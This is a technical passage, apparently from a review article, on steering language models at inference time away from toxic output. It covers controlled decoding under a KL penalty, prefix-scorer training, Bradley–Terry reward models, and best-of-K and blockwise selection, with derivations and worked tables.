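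The raw counts are 40 wins and 23 losses. If the raters had no preference, a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time, so the evidence is fairly weak. The result is also less favourable than the automatic scores. If the two methods produced toxic text independently, at the Perspective API's measured rates of 10.1% and 29.5%, rectification would be the only non-toxic one in about 27% of pairs and the only toxic one in about 7%. The raters' share of wins matches that estimate, but their share of losses is twice as high. Part of the gap may come from pairs in which neither text crossed the API's toxicity threshold but the raters still found one worse. Three annotators who judged the same 50 pairs agreed only moderately on which text was more toxic.

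## Weighting tokens by expected reward under a KL penalty: controlled decoding

Rectification leaves many moderately risky tokens alone, whereas controlled decoding adjusts every token's probability according to how good the response is likely to be. Mudgal and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, aim to maximise expected reward while penalising departures from the base model. For a single token, the exact solution is to multiply its base probability by an exponential of its expected reward.

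They argue for the method on the basis of this solution and its flexibility. A separate network called the prefix scorer makes the predictions. The reward can be anything a program can score, such as harmlessness, length or the quality of a summary. Users can change the steering strength or the mix of rewards while the system is running. Methods that build the reward into the model's weights need a new training run for each change.

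### What the KL penalty protects

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a language model trained only to maximise reward ends up putting all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, or on several texts if they tie. They call this distribution collapse. A better reward wouldn't prevent it, because even a perfect measure of human preferences would leave a model writing the same thing every time. In practice, researchers have seen less fluent and more repetitive output in tasks including translation, dialogue and code.

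A reward for avoiding toxicity is especially easy to satisfy with useless replies, such as an empty one or the same remark about the weather in answer to every prompt.

The usual remedy is to subtract the KL divergence from the reward. For whole responses, the best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda r(x,y)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and λ the strength of the reward against the penalty. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. Suppose toxic responses have a reward of −1, all others have 0, and λ is 2. Each toxic response then becomes 0.14 times as probable as before, relative to the harmless ones. The harmless responses keep their old proportions. If the base model found a fluent reply a thousand times as probable as a clumsy one, it still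 does, and this is how the penalty preserves fluency and variety.

The penalty also limits the damage from errors in the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this damage with a "gold" reward model standing in for human judgement. The researchers optimised a language model against an imperfect copy, the proxy, and tracked the gold reward. With reinforcement learning it followed

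$$R = d\,(c_1 - c_2 \ln d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fitted constants. The gold reward rises at first, peaks at $d = e^{c_1/c_2 - 1}$ and then falls, although the proxy reward may still be climbing.

However, the same experiments suggest that the penalty has limited benefits. It raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward. It seems to help by stopping the policy before it diverges too far.

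How much divergence to allow depends on the data used to train the reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a rule in which the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of human comparisons and $K$ is the permitted divergence. They tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Under this rule, $K$ should grow with the logarithm of $M$, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats of divergence (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms).

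### The best distribution for the next token

Mudgal and colleagues apply the same trade-off to one token at a time. Write $V(s,a)$ for the value of the prefix $s$ after token $a$ has joined it, with the base model writing the rest. The advantage of a policy $\pi$ is the improvement in value that it brings at this step:

$$A(s;\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,V(s,a) - V(s)$$

The base model has an advantage of zero, because $V(s)$ is already the average over its own choices. The objective is

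$$J_\lambda(s;\pi) = \lambda A(s;\pi) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

When λ is 0, only the penalty counts and the best policy is the base model itself. For any other λ, the solution takes a few lines. Writing out both terms gives

$$J_\lambda = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[\lambda V(s,a) - \ln\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right] - \lambda V(s)$$

Because $\lambda V$ equals $\ln e^{\lambda V}$, everything in the bracket fits into one logarithm:

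$$J_\lambda = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{\lambda V(s,a)}}{\pi(a \mid s)} - \lambda V(s)$$

The numerators are weights that don't add up to one. Call their sum $Z(s)$, and let $q(a \mid s)$ be each weight divided by $Z(s)$, so that $q$ is a proper policy. Substituting $q$ gives

$$J_\lambda = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q) + \ln Z(s) - \lambda V(s)$$

Only the divergence depends on $\pi$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $q$. The unique best policy is therefore

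$$\pi^*_\lambda(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{\lambda V(s,a)}}{Z(s)}$$

In a running system this means adding $\lambda V(s,a)$ to the logit of each token and then sampling as usual.

The three tokens from the rectification example had risks of 0.8, 0.1 and 0. Their chances of a harmless ending, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0, can serve as values if a harmless response earns 1 and a toxic one 0. Rewards of 0 and −1 would give the same policy. They lower every value by 1, which divides every weight by $e^\lambda$, and the division by $Z(s)$ cancels this. With λ at 2:

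| Token | Base probability | Value | $e^{2V}$ | Weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.49 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 6.05 | 1.81 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.0 | 7.39 | 0.74 | 0.21 |

The chance of a toxic ending falls from 51% to 26%, at a KL divergence of 0.24 nats. Other strengths give the following results:

| λ | Final A, B and C | Chance of a toxic ending | KL divergence |
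|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 51% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 | 38% | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.26, 0.53, 0.21 | 26% | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.04, 0.62, 0.34 | 9% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.00, 0.52, 0.47 | 5% | 1.03 |

At λ = 5, token A has almost no probability. Raising λ to 10 mostly moves probability from B to C, even though B leads to a harmless ending nine times out of ten. If λ kept growing, the distribution over this one token would collapse, with all the probability going to C.

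The formula gives the next-token distribution with the highest expected reward at a given divergence from the base model, provided that the values are exact and the base model writes everything after this token. But the steered model writes the rest, so critics argue that the method predicts the wrong thing. Mudgal and colleagues themselves describe their tokenwise problem as more restrictive than optimising the whole response.

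### Training the prefix scorer

Controlled decoding needs a network that predicts the expected reward of the finished response from unfinished text. Some earlier methods instead score the unfinished text with a reward model built for finished responses, but *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained only on comparisons of full responses may give partial ones arbitrary scores. Its training includes no partial responses, so their scores need not reflect how the text will end. Mudgal and colleagues train the predictive network in two ways.

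CD-FUDGE extends the training scheme of Yang and Klein from yes-or-no attributes to any reward. The base model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and every prefix of the response gets that score as its target. If the base model's reply is 50 tokens long and scores −1, the scorer sees 50 prefixes, each with a target of −1. Training minimises the squared error

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \left(V_\theta(s_t) - r\right)^2$$

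where $V_\theta$ is the scorer's prediction and $r$ is the reward of the finished response. After "he grabbed her" in the earlier example, the target is always either −1 or 0 and never the true value of −0.40. Averaged over many responses, though, the squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(V_\theta(s) - r)^2 \mid s\right] = \left(V_\theta(s) - V(s)\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(r \mid s)$$

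The variance doesn't depend on the scorer, so the scorer can reduce the average error only by moving closer to the true value.

Mudgal and colleagues use this to prove convergence. They first show that the gradient from base-model samples equals, on average, the gradient that training on the unknown true values would give. They then prove that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, converges to the best weights under some regularity conditions. The most demanding of these, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, requires that the gradient be close to zero only where the loss is close to its minimum. This prevents training from getting stuck at poor solutions, but neural networks generally aren't guaranteed to satisfy it. The result that CD-FUDGE has the right target on average is therefore more secure than the convergence result. The method needs fresh responses from the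 base model, because responses by people or by another model would teach the scorer how those authors tend to finish a text.

CD-Q, Mudgal and colleagues' own proposal, works backwards from the ending one token at a time. For a finished response the target is the reward. For an unfinished prefix it is the average of the scorer's current predictions one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities:

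$$v(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,V_\theta(s,a)$$

Each update treats this target as a constant. Once the scorer's values after "her", "his" and "the" are correct, CD-Q computes the prompt's exact value of −0.225 in one step, whereas CD-FUDGE would need many sampled endings to approach it.

CD-Q can train on responses from any source, and the reward model can score them in advance. But training needs the base model's full next-token distribution at every prefix, which is hard to get from an API that returns only a few probabilities. The training targets consist of the scorer's own predictions, which are wrong at first, and the convergence proof doesn't cover this procedure. Mudgal and colleagues point to a modified version that other researchers have proved to converge.

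One test of the two scorers used a reward that depended only on response length, so the correct answer was known exactly. CD-Q predicted the length of finished replies from Reddit conversations much more accurately than CD-FUDGE, whose predictions were noisy. This is as expected, since CD-Q averages over next tokens while CD-FUDGE learns from single outcomes.

### Capping, multiplying and exponential weighting

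Rectification and controlled decoding can use the same prediction. With a reward of −1 for a toxic ending, $V(s,a)$ is minus the probability that the base model will write something toxic after token $a$. This is also what SARSA estimates as $Q^{\pi}_D(s,a)$ when its training texts are ordinary samples from the base model. SARSA's target uses the next token that occurs in the text, while CD-Q's target averages over all possible next tokens. The two targets agree on average if the base model sampled the token in the text.

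The actual training texts for rectification included only the most and least toxic of ten continuations, so they were not ordinary samples. This selection would harm CD-FUDGE in the same way as SARSA, because both learn how often each ending occurs in the data. It should harm CD-Q less, because CD-Q takes the next-token probabilities directly from the base model. The selection therefore affects which prefixes CD-Q trains on but not how it weights the tokens that follow. CD-Q still has to estimate the values of tokens that never appear in the data.

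Given the same estimates, the rules differ in what they do to the probabilities. FUDGE multiplies each base probability by the chance of a good ending, which for the three tokens gives 0.24, 0.55 and 0.20. The last column below is the objective $J_\lambda$ with λ at 2:

| Rule | Final A, B and C | Chance of a toxic ending | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 51% | 0 | 0 |
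| Cap, no threshold | 0.33, 0.50, 0.17 | 32% | 0.14 | 0.242 |
| Cap, threshold of 0.3 | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 7.5% | 0.92 | −0.046 |
| Multiply by the value | 0.24, 0.55, 0.20 | 25% | 0.26 | 0.257 |
| Exponential, λ = 2 | 0.26, 0.53, 0.21 | 26% | 0.24 | 0.258 |

The exponential rule has the highest objective, as the derivation guarantees, but its lead over multiplication is negligible. Even the cap is close to optimal for the amount of toxicity it removes. An exponential rule with λ at 1.5 brings the chance of a toxic ending to 32%, the same as the cap, and reduces the divergence by less than 1% compared with the cap. The rule's exact shape matters little here, where one token carries nearly all the risk.

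It matters more for moderate risks, such as "her" in the "grabbed" example, where the cap leaves the chance of a toxic ending at 22.5%. Multiplication lowers it to 18.5%, and the exponential rule with λ at 2 lowers it to 16.6%, with a divergence of only 0.06 nats. Multiplication removes a token that is certain to end in toxicity, while the exponential rule with λ at 2 leaves it 14% of its original weight relative to a safe token. Because controlled decoding never bans a token outright, a developer who wants to exclude slurs altogether would have to add a blocklist or use a very large λ, which would also penalise small risks heavily.

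These rules have little effect when the base model assigns almost all the probability to one risky token. Suppose a token with a risk of 0.8 has a base probability of 0.99, and the only other token is safe. The risky token keeps a probability of about 0.95 under multiplication, under the exponential rule with λ = 2, and under the cap with plain rescaling. Avoiding it requires either a threshold that removes the token or a much larger λ. With λ = 10, its probability drops to about 0.03.

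FUDGE's multiplication has no equivalent of λ. Yang and Klein mention that users could strengthen FUDGE by scaling the classifier's output, but they don't because the result would no longer follow from Bayes' rule. Multiplication also requires probabilities, whereas the exponential works for any reward with an upper limit, including negative rewards. This generality is the best argument for controlled decoding over FUDGE, and it matters most for rewards less clear-cut than toxicity. Mudgal and colleagues tested controlled decoding on length, helpfulness and harmlessness, and summaries, but not on RealToxicityPrompts, so their results don't show whether it would beat rectification on that benchmark.

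### From pairwise preferences to a single reward

People find it hard to score a reply's helpfulness consistently, but they can usually say which of two replies they prefer. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) collected such choices from crowdworkers, and Mudgal and colleagues used this preference data. Part of the data concerns helpfulness. The rest concerns harmlessness and comes from red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful replies.

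The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns these choices into scores. It assumes that each reply has a reward and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. To train a reward model, researchers adjust a network until its rewards make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair this means minimising

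$$-\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y^+) - r(y^-))}}$$

where $y^+$ is the reply that the person preferred. The choices say nothing about the absolute level of the rewards, since adding a constant to both leaves the difference as it was. Controlled decoding doesn't need the level either, because a constant cancels when the weights are normalised.

Mudgal and colleagues started from PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, and trained one network with a single output on the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs together. The reward for steering is the logarithm of the probability that this network assigns to a reply being good, so it is never above zero and falls steeply as that probability approaches zero.

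Combining helpfulness and harmlessness into one score has a drawback, because the same network has to learn that a refusal may be the better reply to a dangerous request and the worse reply to an innocent one that merely sounds dangerous. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness pairs, harmlessness pairs or both, all drawn from the same data. The models trained only for harmlessness chose the right reply 99% of the time when a refusal was right, but only 6% of the time on a test of questions that deserve an answer.

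The mixed models often did worse than the specialists. When at least one specialist judged a case correctly, the mixed model did so too about 57% of the time on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. This measure is strict because it includes cases that a specialist got right by luck. Larger models may also handle both goals better. But even when the mixed models chose correctly, their scores were closer to zero. In controlled decoding, a smaller gap between the scores of good and bad replies has the same effect as a lower λ, so using the mixed models' rewards also weakens the steering.

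Separate scorers would avoid some of this. The value function is an average, and averages add up, so the value for a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of the separate values:

$$V(s,a) = w_1 V_1(s,a) + w_2 V_2(s,a)$$

A developer could train one prefix scorer for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then choose the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ during decoding. FUDGE can also combine several predictors, but it assumes the attributes are independent given the text so far. Summing expected rewards doesn't require this assumption, which is false for helpfulness and harmlessness. Mudgal and colleagues combined rewards this way to control length. Steering for helpfulness and harmlessness made replies longer, so they added a negative reward for length, which kept replies at their original length but reduced the improvement.

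### How well the scorers predict preferences

Controlled decoding depends on the accuracy of the prefix scorer. Mudgal and colleagues counted how often each network gave the higher score to the reply people had preferred, using 1,500 test pairs from the preference data. The full reward model was right 70.9% of the time, CD-Q 63.1% and CD-FUDGE 62.9%. Guessing would give 50%, so the scorers keep only about three-fifths of the reward model's advantage over chance. With 1,500 pairs, the gap between the two scorers is far too small to show that either is more accurate.

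The 71% may be close to the best that such data allow. Korbak and colleagues note that the crowdworkers behind this data set agreed with the researchers on only 63% of comparisons, and a network cannot consistently predict choices that people make inconsistently. The drop from 71% to 63% is harder to explain, because the scorers were trained on the reward model's scores and had the complete replies in this test. Prediction should be harder still during decoding, when they have only the beginning of a reply. Mudgal and colleagues blame noisy training data and describe the test as a sanity check that is necessary but not sufficient for a scorer to work.

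The exponential makes these errors more serious as λ grows. If the scorer overrates a token by 0.5, the token's weight is 2.7 times too high with λ at 2 and 148 times too high with λ at 10. A vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens gives the scorer many chances to make such a mistake, mostly on improbable tokens it has rarely seen in that context. FUDGE considers only the base model's 200 most probable tokens at each step. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026), which still uses the exponential rule, also scores only the most probable candidates. This restriction is meant to save computation, but it also keeps overrated improbable tokens out of the text.

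The scorers' weakness showed in the dialogue tests. Reweighting single tokens produced replies that were little more helpful or harmless than those from competing methods, but replies improved substantially when the same scorers were used to choose among sampled blocks of text.

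## Choosing among sampled continuations

Selection requires far less than reweighting, which needs a usable value for every candidate token at every step. The base model writes several continuations as usual, a scorer ranks them, and the system keeps the top one. Because the base model could have written any of these continuations on its own, a scoring error may promote a mediocre one but can't force in an absurd token. Only the order of the scores matters, so even a large overestimate can do no more than put the wrong candidate first. Selection also works on any model that returns text, even if the provider doesn't reveal probabilities.

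### Best-of-K

In the simplest version, best-of-K, the base model writes $K$ full responses, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest reward. This needs no prefix scorer, because the reward model judges only finished text. The number of samples, instead of λ, controls the strength of the steering.

The divergence from the base model has a simple upper bound. Rank every response that the base model could write from worst to best, and let $u$ be a response's position, measured as the share of the base model's samples that score lower. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $K$ samples lands at $u$ with density $Ku^{K-1}$, which crowds toward 1 as $K$ grows. The divergence between the two distributions is

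$$\int_0^1 K u^{K-1} \ln\left(K u^{K-1}\right) du = \ln K - \frac{K-1}{K}$$

| K | Bound on the KL divergence | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 50 | 2.93 | 98% |

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the chosen response scores higher than one fresh sample from the base model, with a tie counting as half a win. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the win rate cannot exceed $K/(K+1)$. The $K$ candidates and the fresh sample are $K+1$ draws from the same model, so the fresh sample has at least a one in $K+1$ chance of matching or beating the rest. Wins are counted using the reward model's scores, and people may judge the responses differently.

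Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula, which many papers had used as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound and can be far too high. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-K returns the better one with probability $1 - 2^{-K}$, so the true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), while the formula's value grows without limit as K increases.

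Detoxification resembles this counterexample when the reward only separates toxic responses from harmless ones. The prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed" had a 22.5% chance of a toxic ending. With $K = 4$, the user gets a toxic response only if all four samples are toxic, which happens 0.26% of the time. If the system breaks ties at random, the true divergence is 0.24 nats, well below the bound of 0.64. Unlimited samples would raise it only to 0.25.

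Instead of fixing $K$, one can keep sampling until a response passes a threshold, like the sample filter in the rectification tests but without a limit on attempts. If a share $w$ of samples passes, this takes $1/w$ attempts on average, with a divergence of $\ln(1/w)$ and a win rate of $1 - w/2$. When one sample in four passes, it takes four attempts on average, with a divergence of 1.39 and a win rate of 87.5%. Best-of-7 can reach the same win rate at a divergence of 1.09, but it always generates seven responses. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-K gives the better trade-off between reward and divergence, while sampling up to a threshold raises the reward more for the same computation.

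### Selecting block by block

Best-of-K makes the user wait until all $K$ responses are complete, which is a nuisance if the prompt asks for an essay. Large improvements can also require an impractical number of samples. Mudgal and colleagues therefore apply the same idea to short stretches of text, using the prefix scorer to judge unfinished responses:

1. The base model samples $K$ continuations of the current prefix, each $M$ tokens long.
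2. The prefix scorer predicts the final reward for each of them.
3. The system adds the block with the highest prediction to the prefix and discards the others.
4. The process repeats from the longer prefix until the chosen block ends the response.

The user can read each block as soon as the system has chosen it. If $M$ is longer than any response, the procedure becomes best-of-K, with the prefix scorer in place of the reward model.

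The divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences of its blocks, and each block is a best-of-K choice. For a response of $L$ tokens, this gives an upper bound of

$$\left\lceil \frac{L}{M} \right\rceil \left( \ln K - \frac{K-1}{K} \right)$$

where the brackets round up to a whole number of blocks. If the length varies, the bound uses the average number of blocks. A response of 128 tokens in blocks of 32, with $K = 4$, has four blocks and a divergence of at most 2.55. The bound holds for any scorer, however poor, though a poor scorer moves the text away from the base model without improving it.

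Best-of-K reaches the same bound at about $K = 34$, which requires sampling 34 full responses, or 4,352 tokens, compared with 512 tokens for the blockwise version. The blockwise version needs fewer tokens because it builds each choice on the previous ones. Four rounds of four options allow 256 sequences of choices, although the system follows only one and cannot go back if an early block turns out badly.

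### How selection performed in tests

Mudgal and colleagues compared selection with tokenwise controlled decoding and with three methods that retrain the base model: PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and DPO and IPO, which learn from pairs of responses. PaLM 2-XXS was both the base model and the starting point for the prefix scorers. They plotted each method's improvement against its KL divergence from the base model and concentrated on divergences below 10, because policies beyond that show clear signs of overfitting. For best-of-K and blockwise control, they plotted an upper bound on the divergence, so the true trade-offs may be better than the graphs suggest.

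Their cleanest test rewarded long replies to Reddit conversations, because a program can count tokens without error. Blockwise control with the CD-Q scorer matched best-of-K with far fewer samples, producing about the same length and divergence at $K = 6$ as best-of-K did at $K = 50$. Tokenwise control did worse than both but better than PPO, DPO and IPO. Blockwise control did much worse with the CD-FUDGE scorer, which the researchers attribute to that scorer's noisy length predictions.

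In the helpfulness and harmlessness test, PaLM 2-L, a much larger model, judged each reply against one from the base model. Blockwise control clearly outperformed tokenwise control with either scorer, but neither matched best-of-K. With $K = 32$, blockwise CD-Q won about 70% of the comparisons. Selecting among 32 full responses by the judge's own preferences could have won up to 97%, so much of the potential gain is lost to mismatches among the reward model, the prefix scorer and the judge.

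This test is weaker evidence about toxicity than its name suggests. The judge was asked which reply was more "helpful, polite, honest, sophisticated, emotionally aware, and humble-but-knowledgeable", with no mention of harm. The prompts were Reddit conversations, not attempts to provoke dangerous replies. Mudgal and colleagues also report that alignment techniques were inconsistent at improving safety, and they urge extreme care in using them for that purpose.

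Longer replies probably account for some of the gain, since the win rate of blockwise CD-FUDGE fell when the researchers added the length penalty. The judge may favour long replies, or helpful replies may need more words, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

The summarisation test used Reddit posts and a reward model trained on people's choices between summaries. Blockwise CD-Q beat IPO, and best-of-K beat both. The judge's instructions again covered helpfulness, politeness and the other listed qualities, but not whether a summary was accurate or complete.

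Smaller blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. One possible reason is that the divergence bound grows with the number of choices. In a 128-token response, cutting the block size from 32 tokens to 8 increases the number of choices from four to sixteen, which raises the bound from 2.55 to 10.2 at $K = 4$. To stay near the original bound, the system would have to choose between only two candidates each time. The scorer also has less text to use for each choice. The researchers did not test blocks longer than 32 tokens because the savings over best-of-K would disappear.

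### Why selection can beat the optimal tokenwise rule

Choosing the best of a few samples works better than the tokenwise rule, even though the rule is the exact solution to its own objective. That objective covers only the next token, while the tests measure reward and divergence over whole responses.

In the "grabbed" example, banning the token "her" adds 0.69 nats of KL divergence and still leaves a 5% chance of a toxic ending if the base model writes the rest. Best-of-4 adds 0.24 nats and leaves a 0.26% chance. It adds less because it keeps the harmless sentences among those that begin with "her", which are 60% of them. Tokenwise control would also steer the later tokens, and so keep some of these sentences, but it has to lower the probability of "her" before it is known which ones will be harmless.

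Best-of-K does not produce the exponentially weighted distribution that is optimal for whole responses, but it can come very close to the same trade-off. Beirami and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has only three possible responses. Their formulas give the following results if the reward for a response is its chance of beating a base-model sample:

| | Base model | Best-of-4 | Best policy at the same divergence |
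|---|---|---|---|
| Worst response | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Middle response | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Best response | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Win rate | 50% | 71.7% | 72.4% |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.445 | 0.445 |

Best-of-4 has a win rate less than one percentage point below the optimal policy's. It returns the worst response only about a fifth as often, which is an advantage if that response is toxic.

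*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) extends the result to long texts by proving that best-of-K approaches the optimal policy as responses grow longer, in a setting where the optimal policy draws each token independently of the others. The number of samples must grow as $e^{m\delta}$, where $m$ is the length and $\delta$ is the permitted divergence per token. At 0.02 nats per token, a 128-token response needs about 13 samples, and a 1,000-token response needs about 485 million. Best-of-K is therefore close to optimal for long texts only in theory, which is a good argument for working in blocks.

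Language models don't draw tokens independently. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) examines whether the result still holds when the text comes from a Markov chain, in which the next token depends on what came just before, and the reward is a sum of local contributions. The result holds if the divergence per token between best-of-K and the optimal policy shrinks to zero.

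Noise in the scorers is another likely reason for the gap between selection and reweighting. Two candidates may differ clearly in tone after 32 tokens, but after one token their difference in value is often smaller than the scorer's error. The length test complicates this explanation, because the noisy CD-FUDGE scorer worked well tokenwise and poorly in blocks. Picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to favour a candidate whose score is too high by chance. Reweighting at a moderate λ makes many small adjustments, and some of their errors may cancel. Noise can therefore harm either method, so the mismatch between tokenwise and whole-response objectives is the more secure explanation.

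### What the base model rarely writes

Selection can only return what the base model samples. Under best-of-K, no response can become more than $K$ times as probable as it is under the base model. This protects fluency, since a response that the base model almost never writes stays rare, but it also limits how much selection can reduce toxicity after a hostile prompt.

Suppose the next token is risky 99% of the time and safe 1% of the time. Reweighting with λ at 10 chose the safe token about 97% of the time in the earlier example. With $K = 4$, the safe token appears among the samples only 4% of the time, and with $K = 50$ only 39%. Reweighting has its clearest advantage in this situation, provided its values are accurate.

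The number of samples needed depends on how often the base model gives a good response. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, assume that it does so with probability at least $\gamma$ for almost every prompt. Then $\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}$ samples contain at least one good response with probability $1 - \epsilon$. For a 99% chance of at least one harmless continuation, 46 samples are enough if one continuation in ten is harmless, and about 4,600 if one in a thousand is.

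The system still has to recognise the good response. Hanneke and colleagues treat this as a separate learning problem, in which each response is either good or bad and no reward model is given in advance. Their procedure learns to compare two responses, then runs a tournament among the candidates. Whether it can learn from a finite number of labelled examples depends on a particular kind of list, made up of prompts with two responses each. Every way of labelling one response in each pair good and the other bad agrees with some permitted reward function, so the labels on some pairs give the learner no information about the others. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a finite number of labelled examples is enough if and only if there is a limit to how long such a list can be.

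### When more samples make the output worse

Errors in the reward model become more harmful as $K$ grows. Suppose the base model writes a certain kind of toxic response once in a thousand samples, and the reward model mistakenly gives it the highest score. The base model's users would almost never see it. Best-of-K returns it whenever it appears among the samples, which happens 0.4% of the time with $K = 4$, 5% with $K = 50$ and 63% with $K = 1{,}000$. The reward model may still be very accurate on average, because the error affects so few samples.

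Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give a general account of this effect. They measure the reward model's error $\varepsilon$ as the root mean square difference between its scores and the true reward, over samples from the base model. They measure how well the base model covers good responses by comparing it with an ideal policy $\pi^*$:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

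If the ideal policy simply leaves out all toxic responses, $C$ is one divided by the share of responses that are harmless. When 5% are harmless, $C$ is 20. The shortfall of best-of-K from the ideal policy's reward is then, up to a constant factor and for large enough $K$, at most

$$R\,\frac{C \ln(R/\varepsilon)}{K} + \varepsilon\sqrt{K}$$

where $R$ is the highest possible reward. The left term shrinks as more samples make it likelier that a good response is among them. The right term grows because more samples also bring in rare responses that the reward model overrates. Huang and colleagues prove that the growth is real in the worst case, so adding samples can eventually make the output worse without limit other than the range of the reward. The best $K$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which developers seldom know and which differ from prompt to prompt.

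Best-of-K may not be optimal even with the best choice of $K$. The researchers show that no selection method can guarantee a shortfall below about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, but in some cases best-of-K can't get below about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. With an error of 0.01 and good coverage, these limits are roughly 0.01 and 0.05. The gap closes if no response is much more probable under the ideal policy than under the base model. This condition is reasonable when every response is either toxic or harmless, since the ideal policy then raises the probability of all harmless responses by the same factor. Best-of-K with a well-chosen $K$ should therefore be close to the best possible method for simple detoxification.

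Huang and colleagues also propose a replacement, InferenceTimePessimism, that draws from

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\max\left(\hat r(x,y) - c,\; 0\right)$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $c$ a cutoff calculated from the samples. The system accepts each candidate with a probability proportional to its margin above the cutoff, so a rare response with an inflated score gets only a modest boost and no longer wins automatically. A separate setting controls how cautious the method is. Once there are enough samples, adding more doesn't weaken its guarantee.

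They tested both methods on school mathematics problems, with Phi-3-Mini as the base model and four reward models of increasing size. Best-of-K always used 8,192 samples:

| Reward model | Parameters | Change in accuracy, best-of-K | Change in accuracy, InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
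| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

As the number of samples grew, best-of-K with the weakest reward model first improved on the base model and then fell below it. With the two largest reward models, it still improved accuracy at 8,192 samples. A better reward model made much more difference than a better selection rule. The researchers also gave the new method an advantage by tuning its caution setting while leaving $K$ fixed at a very high number. They note that many differences across their tasks are not statistically significant, and suggest that best-of-K does well because the answers are either right or wrong.

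### Cheaper sampling

*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the number of samples that selection discards. It starts from rejection sampling, which can draw from the optimal response-level policy one step at a time. The base model proposes a next step, and the system accepts it with probability $e^{\lambda(V_{\text{soft}} - b)}$. Here $V_{\text{soft}}$ is the soft value, a version of the value function that averages exponentiated rewards, and $b$ is an upper bound on all soft values.

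This wastes most proposals when every option is far below the ceiling, which is 0 for rewards between −1 and 0. After a hostile prompt, all the likely next tokens might have soft values near −0.5. With λ at 5, the system would then accept only 8% of proposals and need about 12 for each token, even though the likely tokens differ little in value.

Madhow and colleagues replace the fixed ceiling with a learned one that depends on the text so far. In this example it would drop to about −0.5, and the system would accept one of the first proposals. The learned ceiling is sometimes too low, and the system then accepts the best options less often than it should relative to the others. Users set how often this may happen, and allowing it more often makes the system faster but less accurate. They can also get a small improvement from a small increase in computation, whereas best-of-K at least doubles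 the computation.

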